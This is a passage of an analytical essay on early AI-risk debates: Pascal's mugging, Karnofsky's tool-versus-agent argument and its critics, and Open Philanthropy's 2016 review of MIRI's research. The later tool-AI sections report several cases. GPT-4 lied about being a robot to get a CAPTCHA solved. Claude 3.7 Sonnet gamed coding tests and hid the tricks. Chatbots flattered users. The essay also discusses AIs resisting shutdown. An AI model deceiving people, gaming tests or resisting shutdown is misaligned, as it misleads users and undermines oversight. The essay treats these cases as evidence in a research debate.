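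Some supporters argued openly that a small chance of a huge benefit could justify a donation. Karnofsky heard this argument often, and Matthews heard it at the 2015 conference at Google. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Scott Alexander agreed with Matthews that the argument was philosophically shaky, but said that people worried about AI neither depended on it nor used it very often. Matthews had written that nobody could tell whether an AI charity would cut the odds of doom by 10^-17 or by a vastly smaller number. He was right that nobody can measure such differences, but a person would need to know a great deal about AI to be confident that a charity's effect was as small as 10^-17.

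Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed about Pascal's mugging but disagreed about the Institute. In surveys since then, many AI researchers have put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, which makes it much harder to dismiss the danger as a Pascal's mugging. But the surveys do not help a donor judge whether a particular organization can reduce that danger.

### Later philosophy

Philosophers have since shown that tiny probabilities are a problem for every theory of choice. Beckstead returned to the subject with Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, which describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and reduce the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket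 for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas proved that every way of ranking gambles with a small chance of a huge benefit has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that people should give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something good enough. It may be timid, meaning that people may refuse a slightly higher risk no matter how much they could gain by it. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

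In *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson defended taking gambles that offer a tiny chance of a huge benefit. He argued that people who refuse such gambles face worse problems, such as letting their choices depend on events they cannot affect, like what happened in ancient India. Christian Tarsney took a middle position, requiring people to take a gamble only if it gave them at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. He showed that, because people are already very uncertain how well the world will go, this rule favors many gambles with a high expected value but not those that depend on extremely small chances.

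GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a less formal approach called cluster thinking, in which people weigh several lines of argument and let no single one decide. On this view, people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning, even after adjusting their probabilities for that doubt.

A donor in 2012 did not need to settle these questions before giving. Anyone who thought the Institute had a 1% chance of greatly reducing the danger, and did not share Karnofsky's fear that its work might increase the danger, could support it without being reckless.

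## Would advanced AI be a tool or an agent?

One of Karnofsky's technical objections in his 2012 post was that the Singularity Institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, acting on its own, when programmers could instead build a safer tool that only advised people. People were still debating this objection more than ten years later, long after the rest of the post had stopped getting attention, and changes in AI have since settled parts of it.

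### The Google Maps comparison

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the suggestion can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky wrote that the program has no reason to trick anyone, because its behavior is not driven by a single quantity it is trying to maximize.

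In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both first calculate, from the data they already have, which action would most increase a chosen quantity. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from what follows can build either one, and Karnofsky believed this was possible with nearly all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to list and score its options before it acts.

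Karnofsky argued that a general AI that worked like this could be enormously useful and much safer than an agent. People could inspect its reasoning and test a proposed set of goals before giving them to any machine that acts. Since the Institute hoped to build an agent and was laying the groundwork for others to do so, he concluded that it was in effect advocating something more dangerous than ordinary software development.

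The Institute and its allies had discussed a similar idea, Oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. Karnofsky replied that such discussions involved an agent with its own goals, which people had either confined or carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool would not want anything, so although it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, it would not do so on purpose.

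Karnofsky had already heard three arguments against tools. The first was that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, and that software able to improve itself so much would probably be a very useful tool already. The second was that an AI would have to act to collect data. He thought it could recommend what data to collect, and that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security.

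Karnofsky was most bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing on the question. In a 2008 paper that supporters often recommended to him, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, and so assumed the point Karnofsky disputed. The closest thing to an answer was an old post by Yudkowsky, who wrote that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals "in order to decide how to think".

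### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in 2012 with four connected points. The first was that a tool and an agent would work in much the same way internally. Either one would need to predict the world, find good plans and work out what people want. He wrote that a specialist in Friendly AI could help with both, just as someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges could also use it to sell bananas. He would assemble mostly the same team for either. A tool that did not rewrite its own code would avoid only one of the difficulties.

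His second point was that the proposal sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in plain English. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that went through every possible action, predicted the outcome of each, scored it, and reported the best. Even Google Maps cannot check every route, so it takes shortcuts, and its answer depends on them as well as on the scores. Harder problems require new methods. Researchers needed about 30 years to find a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and a machine that outdid them would have to do original computer science, which is very different from ranking a list of actions.

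The last step, reporting the answer, was difficult too. If someone asked IBM's chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool said that a certain DNA sequence would make a protein that cures cancer, no human could check the claim by reading the sequence. Telling the tool to prefer plans that people understand, or predictions that come true, would create other problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

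*Superintelligence 16*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests a partial remedy. The machine could search for the best plan for a person to carry out, rather than the best words to say to that person. It would score each plan as if someone were going to follow it, so making a plan more persuasive would not raise its score. This would remove much of the incentive to manipulate people, though they might still miss a harmful side effect of the plan they chose.

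Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent, arguing that Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and many others had thought about the dangers or the future of AI without proposing tools as the obvious solution. A reader answered that Andrew Ng and the computer designer Jeff Hawkins both considered tools the most likely approach. A long list of rival ideas was also a poor excuse for not defending the assumption behind the Institute's own argument. Yudkowsky had a stronger answer to the claim that practically all software runs as a tool. He pointed out that cars adjust their own fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds.

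Finally, he argued that choosing between designs is a job for specialists. People who do not study charities for a living miss things that GiveWell's staff would notice, and he thought the same was true of AI safety. This was a reasonable case for having such specialists, even if tools were the right answer, but it did not show that the Institute's staff were the right people for the job.

The two men continued in the comments, where Karnofsky proposed a tool based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking AI. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register next, by combining a gigantic number of programs, and that its builders would have no idea what those programs represented. Karnofsky thought good displays usually solved such problems in ordinary software. Yudkowsky brought up the blend of 107 algorithms that won a million-dollar contest to predict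 which films Netflix customers would like. Karnofsky guessed that its designers could see why it recommended what it did, but neither man had checked. This mattered because a tool loses most of the safety Karnofsky claimed for it if people have to take its advice on trust.

### Bostrom and Gwern

Bostrom thought tool AI might only seem safe. In *Superintelligence* he observed that people want software that "simply does what it is programmed to do", but ordinary software very often fails to do what its programmers intended. The danger would grow if programmers specified only what counts as success and left the machine to search for a way to achieve it. It might find a solution that met their criteria but that nobody wanted.

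A powerful search might also include planning how to conduct the search. Bostrom imagined software whose plan began with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it, in a passage that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom argued that if agent-like behavior could arise by accident, it would be better to design an agent deliberately, because programmers could then see more easily what governed its choices. His scenario requires software that can carry out its plan for the search, which a careful builder would try to prevent. But Bostrom had explained how the calculating step, which Karnofsky had treated as harmless, could itself become dangerous.

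*Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, argued that almost any plan will work better if the AI that produced it helps to supervise it. A machine that ranks plans by how well they work would therefore favor plans that bring people back for more advice, even if being consulted is not one of its goals.

In 2016 Gwern argued that tools would not stay tools even if they were safe, because people would rather arrive without driving than get good directions, and would rather have profits than advice about shares. Keeping a person in charge is also slow. If human checking takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's speed. Chess showed how the human role might shrink. In matches between teams that combined people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007 teams were increasingly losing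 because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern added that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its data and try things out learns more than one limited to a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern counted many things as actions, however, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. Karnofsky could have accepted such a choice in a tool, because it changes nothing in the outside world. The economic argument was stronger, and it did not depend on agents being more intelligent.

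By then, Karnofsky had growing doubts of his own. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he gave two technical reasons for them. First, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Second, neural networks trained on large amounts of data seemed extremely hard to understand from the inside. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had thought them unlikely. In 2016 he still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that nobody could make the approach work.

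### General tools were possible

The first general-purpose AI that most people used was much closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the Institute's. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, answered questions and wrote text on almost any subject, but it affected the world only when a person read its answers and acted on them. The model behind it had learned most of what it knew by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which warns against building agents, describes a model trained only in this way as having no goal, in the sense that it does not act to bring about a preferred state of the world.

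This counts in Karnofsky's favor. Yudkowsky had thought that a question-answering AI would need goals to think well, but such models came to know a great deal without their makers writing down any goal. They could also understand what the user wants, which was one of the parts of Karnofsky's sketch that Yudkowsky had called "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how it would work.

A 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, shows how much that mattered. One participant recalled a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI described how hard it is to get a machine to fill a cauldron. A machine that maximizes the chance that the cauldron is full may flood the room, because more water always makes success slightly more certain. The participant argued that a robot run by a language model would fill the cauldron, use common sense and stop when asked.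 Another replied that this would not matter if someone trained a machine to relentlessly pursue a simple goal. That is true, but Karnofsky had claimed only that people did not have to build such a machine.

However, these systems were less purely tools than Google Maps. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could act like an agent. It had learned from the writing of people pursuing goals, so it could imitate them when prompted to. No tool has yet been far more intelligent than people in every way that matters, which was the case that most worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

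### They were not transparent

The evidence on transparency favors Yudkowsky. A language model contains billions of numbers adjusted by training, rather than a list of options with scores, and researchers can explain only parts of what these numbers do. One member of the *Superintelligence* reading group had defended tool AI because he could pause an ordinary problem-solving program and predict its next step. He thought that only opaque methods, such as neural networks, could produce an agent by accident, but companies later built general AI from neural networks.

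Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people some of the view that Karnofsky hoped for. For example, in a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 tried to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. Testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had poor eyesight. But written reasoning sometimes leaves out things that influenced the model's answer.

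People also turned out to be poor at checking these tools' answers. Gwern notes that the people companies paid to rate a model's answers were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong. Training on such ratings teaches a model to please readers as well as inform them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. This is a mild version of the problem Yudkowsky foresaw with a machine that selects its words for their effect on people.

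Karnofsky's preference for software that people can understand has survived in some narrower uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* examined programs that predict crime, insurance losses or the mistreatment of children. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical formulas, largely because more complicated models are harder to test for safety. Gwern's argument suggests that competition should have driven such methods out. But organizations have often accepted less powerful software that they can understand when a mistake could ruin someone's life.

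### They did not stay tools

Gwern was right that companies and their customers would want agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents, and Google announced one that could learn a task from a single demonstration and then plan similar tasks. By late 2026 companies were running dozens or even hundreds of agents together on a single project.

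In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes agents as a continuation of the development that produced earlier language models. Such an agent is a language model with a fairly simple program around it. The program runs the commands the model writes, gives the results back to the model, and repeats until the job is done. In 2011, Tallinn had asked Karnofsky whether it would be trivial to turn a tool into an agent by adding such a loop, and Karnofsky replied that it probably would be.

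Karnofsky was right that calculating an action can be separated from carrying it out, but this has protected people less than he hoped. If one programmer can remove the second step, another can put it back, and there was a lot of money to be made by doing so.

Karnofsky had expected that anyone who released a powerful agent to gain an advantage would be ignoring ordinary caution, and therefore safety research too. The companies did hurry, for commercial reasons. But they increased their agents' independence in stages, often by letting an agent skip human approval for kinds of action that had gone well before. This is close to what he had recommended for collecting data. They also employed safety researchers and used some of their methods. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1*, a 2026 review of AI agents, businesses often surround agents with fixed, automated procedures because agents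 are still too unpredictable to trust with every decision.

This history also weakens the charge that the Institute was promoting the more dangerous design. The Institute did assume that advanced AI would be an agent, and planned to build one. But companies built agents because customers would pay for them, and they did not use the Institute's theory. The Institute probably would not have stopped them even if it had spent those years recommending tools.

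### Cheating without a written goal

Karnofsky's most reassuring claim was that a program without a quantity to maximize would have no reason to deceive anyone. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, yet language models sometimes deceive people. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several cases. The site argues for one side, but its best evidence comes from the AI companies.

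Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally cheated at programming. When asked to write code that would pass a set of tests, it sometimes wrote code that only returned the answers needed to pass, or changed the tests. Users complained that it hid these tricks in different files. Neither they nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat. It probably did so because training had rewarded it for passing tests, and cheating had sometimes earned the reward.

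There was a quantity to maximize after all, but it was in the training process rather than the finished program. Karnofsky's two-step description did not cover this because he was thinking of software that people write line by line. Such cases do not strictly refute him, since he never said that a program trained to score highly would be honest, but they do show that builders cannot make an AI trustworthy just by leaving a goal out of its code. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this point, although the Institute had also expected programmers to write the goal themselves.

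The clearest cases of cheating come from models working through tasks as agents. Models that only answer questions have mostly had other faults, such as flattery and inventing facts. Invented facts are often just mistakes, which Karnofsky allowed for. This suggests he was right to think tools were safer than agents, even if he overstated how safe they were.

Some researchers still want to build tools for this reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would have no lasting goals and could do nothing except produce these estimates. The proposal meets Yudkowsky's demand for a more exact design better than the Google Maps example did, but the paper acknowledges that such a system might still become an agent, through deliberate changes or by accident.

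A safe tool would not stop other people from building agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predicted that advanced AI would consist of many specialized services. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he assumed that somebody would eventually build a dangerous general agent, and hoped that by then people would have tools good enough to detect and contain it.

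## Was MIRI's technical research good and relevant?

Three years after MIRI turned to mathematics, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give it and asked reviewers whether its results were good and whether they would help make AI safe. The reviewers were generally unimpressed on both counts, though they were more confident that progress had been slow than that the research was irrelevant.

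### How the review worked

MIRI's "agent foundations" program was mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should handle logic, uncertainty and decisions. Its largest part, "highly reliable agent design", aimed to describe good reasoning completely enough for people to understand what an advanced AI was doing and why.

Beckstead, who led the investigation, received the five papers or results that MIRI considered its most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. All five were on highly reliable agent design. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei), and two of them read each of the first four. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result and wanted to keep it confidential, so its researchers presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey,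 who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict what the reviewers would think. His predictions make the review a more useful test, because they show what MIRI expected before it saw the verdicts and could try to explain them away.

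### Programs that check their successors

One of the papers, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection, meaning a system's reasoning about systems like itself. Suppose a program can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before it installs a new version, it must prove that the new version won't overwrite the file either. But the new version will also install successors after proving them safe, so the old version must be able to show that the new one's proofs are reliable. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program therefore cannot prove that all the proofs of a successor that reasons exactly as it does are reliable.

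One way around this is to give each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next. Fallenstein and Kumar built such a scheme in HOL, a system of logic for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program that assumes the existence of ten sets of a certain enormous size can accept the proofs of one that assumes nine, which can accept the proofs of one that assumes eight, and so on. Their software could produce the necessary theorems for any chosen number of versions.

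### Guessing the answers to calculations

The other four results were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a reasoner could work out given enough time. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should give it about a 10% chance of being a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is, so the person would have to be as certain of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

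"Inductive Coherence" was about assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between unproved claims. If a program will output a single number, "it will output 0" and "it will output 1" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even before anyone runs the program. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" was about learning from patterns, such as how often 7 has turned up among earlier digits, when the answers to harder calculations may arrive very late. MIRI was most interested in how the two papers fitted together, because the simplest method for each task interfered with the other. The fourth paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", proposed a theory of what makes a guess about a calculation good.

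### The verdicts

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its advisers compared the total output they reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would have been much faster. The comparison covered only part of MIRI's work, so it understates what the institute's several full-time researchers had produced. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and by Soares's count MIRI had put out ten papers on its research programs between January 2015 and March 2016.

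The harshest comments in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) were about the paper on delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the central proof but suspected they could be repaired. This reviewer also found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original problem was a lack of it.

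"Inductive Coherence" did somewhat better. An outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but wrote that MIRI's researchers were "smart guys" without "real computer science sensibilities", while admitting to having only skimmed their other papers. The reviewer also noted that the running time of MIRI's method grew as an exponential of an exponential, and doubted that anyone could tell how close an early answer was to the final one. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected that the paper guaranteed only what a system would eventually believe. Until then the system might be certain of something it had not proved, and a real AI would have to act at some point. The adviser preferred research like recent work on Q-learning, a popular method of training AI by rewards. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimated the rewards its actions would bring, and their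 fix also improved performance.

The reflection paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone, found it exceptionally well written, and guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The main criticism was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

Even this paper did not persuade the advisers that the research was relevant. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected future AI to depend mostly on rules of thumb and to use formal logic only where it helped. The other adviser who read it found it about as promising as other proposals in the field. There was a strong consensus that the research program as a whole was especially unlikely to help if deep learning,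 the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

### What Soares had predicted

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes the forecasts Soares had sent to Beckstead. For each paper, he had estimated the chances of a "good", "meh" or "bad" reception from outside reviewers.

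| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | One very favorable outside review |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic outside reviews |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two mostly negative outside reviews |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |

Soares expected most reviewers not to understand the reflection paper and a few to dismiss it as an attempt at the impossible, but it got the best review of all. His forecasts were better than this suggests, because if the four were independent, together they implied about an even chance that at least one paper would do well. He also wrote that he would be surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. When a reviewer reported gaps in the proof about delays, he conceded that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

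MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from unfavorable reviews. The reflection paper is some evidence against MIRI's claim, since an outsider from the right field understood the paper and admired it, but that field already had clear standards for good work. The papers on logical uncertainty did not fit neatly into any one field, and some of their reviewers were judging them as answers to questions that MIRI had not asked.

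A skeptic in the effective altruism movement thought mediocre research was a much simpler explanation than misunderstanding. He noted that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, so MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing. Soares took much of the blame for the misunderstandings. He said he had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which disasters each piece of research would prevent, when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. But however good the program was, other researchers were unlikely to take it up if a sympathetic specialist could spend 100 hours on it and still not see the case for it.

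### Simple ideas and a missing paper

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to judge safety research by its difficulty. In comments written before the reviews, he said that techniques people could use in a real AI would "probably have very simple cores". He added that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." When MIRI could solve a problem only with hard mathematics, he took this as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

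Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People used to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous, because a powerful AI would have a reason to stop them from using it. Researchers made progress when they turned the joke into the specific problem of making an AI indifferent to whether anybody switches it off. Stuart Armstrong's first solution failed completely, but anyone who had studied it would know not to build a powerful AI without solving that problem.

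Yudkowsky was right that an obvious-looking idea can be valuable. But most are not, and one way for reviewers to tell the difference is to see whether other researchers use the idea. The off-switch problem did well by this measure, since researchers at Russell's center in Berkeley were publishing on closely related questions by 2017. The papers in the review did much less well. Yudkowsky's argument also gave little support to the reflection paper, which impressed people partly because it was hard.

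MIRI complained more specifically that Open Philanthropy had left out "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which was on Soares's original list. The paper is about how players in a game can learn to predict one another when each is also trying to predict the others. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, far more than any of the papers in the table. MIRI had written it with Jan Leike, who later led safety research at OpenAI, and a respected AI conference had accepted it. Open Philanthropy excluded it because it did not meet other criteria, possibly because it built on an earlier paper co-written by Christiano, whose collaborations Open Philanthropy was trying to avoid.

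Including the paper would probably have improved the verdict on quality more than the verdict on relevance, since the advisers doubted the usefulness even of work they admired. Soares also objected that reviewers had judged the two papers on logical uncertainty separately when he thought of them as a single result. He agreed that neither was particularly compelling by itself.

### Logical induction

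MIRI's strongest reply was the fifth result, which none of the outside reviewers had seen. MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and that the criticisms were reasonable, but said that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to this more important result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) made it public that September.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a 30% probability must be willing to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems, and traders try to profit from bad prices before the proofs arrive.

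Suppose the reasoner has not had time to calculate the next 1,000 digits of π, and for each digit, it prices the claim that the digit is a 7 at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share in each claim for a total of $500, pay out $1 on each of the roughly 100 claims that turn out to be true, and keep about $400. If the reasoner cuts its price to 5 cents, another trader can buy one share in each claim for a total of $50 and collect about $100. Neither strategy works at about 10 cents, and 10% is the sensible probability as long as nobody has a quick way to predict the digits.

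The same market also enforces logical relations. If the reasoner prices "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" at 60 cents each, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. One rule therefore produces both abilities that MIRI had found hard to combine.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that sets prices so that no efficient trading program risking only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this and proved that many other good properties follow. For example, the reasoner learns many patterns long before it can prove them, and it comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

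"Logical Induction" calls its own algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and cannot decide which questions are worth working on, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to hold. The adviser's objection to "Inductive Coherence" also applies here, because the theory gives little assurance about a system that has to act soon.

Logical induction has, however, earned considerable respect as mathematics. Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of it from a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding, and this was a major reason it gave MIRI much more money that October. The skeptic who had criticized MIRI's explanation lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman over whether the second assessment would be more favorable, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*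 (2024), a paper on prediction markets, called the result the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. Soares had therefore been right that two unimpressive papers were leading to better work. But most of Open Philanthropy's advisers still doubted that the research would make AI safer.

### Why they disagreed about relevance

Soares partly agreed with the advisers. He did not think practical AI would be based on logic, and he thought people probably would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner with too little time. Soares hoped the research would produce a theory like probability theory, which engineers use to design and analyze systems that only approximate it.

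Soares thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference. He was much more pessimistic than the advisers about making such systems safe without understanding how they reasoned. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of AI people built first.

Soares has so far been wrong on the second point. Companies built very large neural networks, and MIRI's theory did not give them an alternative. His pessimism is harder to judge, because he was concerned with AI far more capable than people, and nobody has tried today's methods on such a system.

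### Dewey's odds

Dewey explained his own view in July 2017 in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He found MIRI's general case appealing. If people do not know how an AI should reason, they will make mistakes in designing it, some of which could be catastrophic in a very powerful system. Basic science had often solved problems that nobody could have listed in advance. He also agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory.

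He still gave the theory only about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. The mathematical model AIXI was very close to what MIRI wanted, but it had apparently not helped anyone do this. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

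Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the program. Other topics MIRI had promoted, such as how to specify human values, had attracted well-known researchers, so general prejudice against MIRI could not be the whole explanation. As counterevidence, he noted that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory, which he believed was a major advance in philosophy. Overall, he put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20%, assuming little other safety research was done.

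He gave about a 75% chance that some other existing research was more promising. He was most hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach that Christiano had done the most to develop. This could work even if the AI had only a very rough understanding of human values. It would still know that people do not want it to kill them, and if it checked with them whenever it was unsure, they could correct smaller errors. Because of this possibility, he lowered his estimate for MIRI's research from 20% to about 10%.

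Dewey's 10% was a guess, but he was clear that he wanted enough of this research to continue for people to find out if he was wrong, since hardly anyone else would support it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. One reader disagreed, arguing that if a line of research had a 10% chance of being crucial to human survival, as many people as possible should work on it. That argument is weaker because the same people could have worked on something Dewey thought more likely to succeed.

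### The replies to Dewey

Soares replied that Dewey had summarized the case fairly well but had overemphasized unknown dangers. He compared the mistakes he feared to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text, which seemed minor at the time but was still causing security flaws decades later. If a careful team built an AI on a flawed design, he expected the AI would most likely fail to work or be visibly unsafe, and that the team couldn't then fix it in time. Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the research would prevent. Soares listed several, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, but said the theory would help with all of them in a general way. This generality made the theory more attractive but also very hard to test.

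Another reader suggested a more modest role for MIRI's theory. Programmers who write software with many processes sharing data use a special logic to state exactly what they want, for instance that every process waiting for a file will eventually get it. The logic describes only part of the system, but it prevents a common kind of mistake. MIRI's theory might be useful in the same way without describing an AI completely. Dewey himself proposed trying it on AlphaGo, since a program that estimates who will win a game of Go without calculating every move is dealing with logical uncertainty. Such an experiment could have given MIRI the feedback Karnofsky had been asking for since 2011.

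Some readers thought Dewey was too generous to Christiano's approach. One argued that it looked better than MIRI's mainly because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize, and that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems. A logical inductor, for example, could be unreliable in much the same ways as a neural network.

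Another objection was that Open Philanthropy's four advisers might share a blind spot, because all of them had a background in machine learning or favored safety research based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, and nobody from MIRI's side seemed to have had a comparable role in judging the OpenAI grant. This was a fair criticism of how Open Philanthropy compared the two organizations, but it is less persuasive as a defense of MIRI's research, because Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the institute.

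Christiano's general direction has had far more influence since then, and Dewey was right that this kind of research would fit the AI people built. But models trained this way still sometimes cheat, so the research has not made MIRI's worries obsolete.

### What became of the program

The case for the research stayed unclear for years. Open Philanthropy still saw much the same basic pros and cons in February 2019. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that researchers disagreed even about how it was supposed to reduce risk, and separated four arguments for it:

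- It might be of some use for safety, without being the most important research to do.
- It might make people less confused about what reasoning and goals are, as calculus and Newton's physics did for people who later wanted to send a rocket to the Moon.
- It might let people build at least one advanced AI that they understood from the ground up.
- It might let them predict how any advanced AI would behave, however somebody had built it.

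The rise of deep learning has weakened some of these arguments more than others. A company that already has a capable neural network has little reason to start again from MIRI's theory. The last argument would still apply to neural networks, but it requires the most from the theory, and nobody has come close to achieving that. The first argument has held up best, mainly because it makes the weakest claim. The Moon comparison may yet prove right, but people have already built capable AI systems without MIRI's theory.

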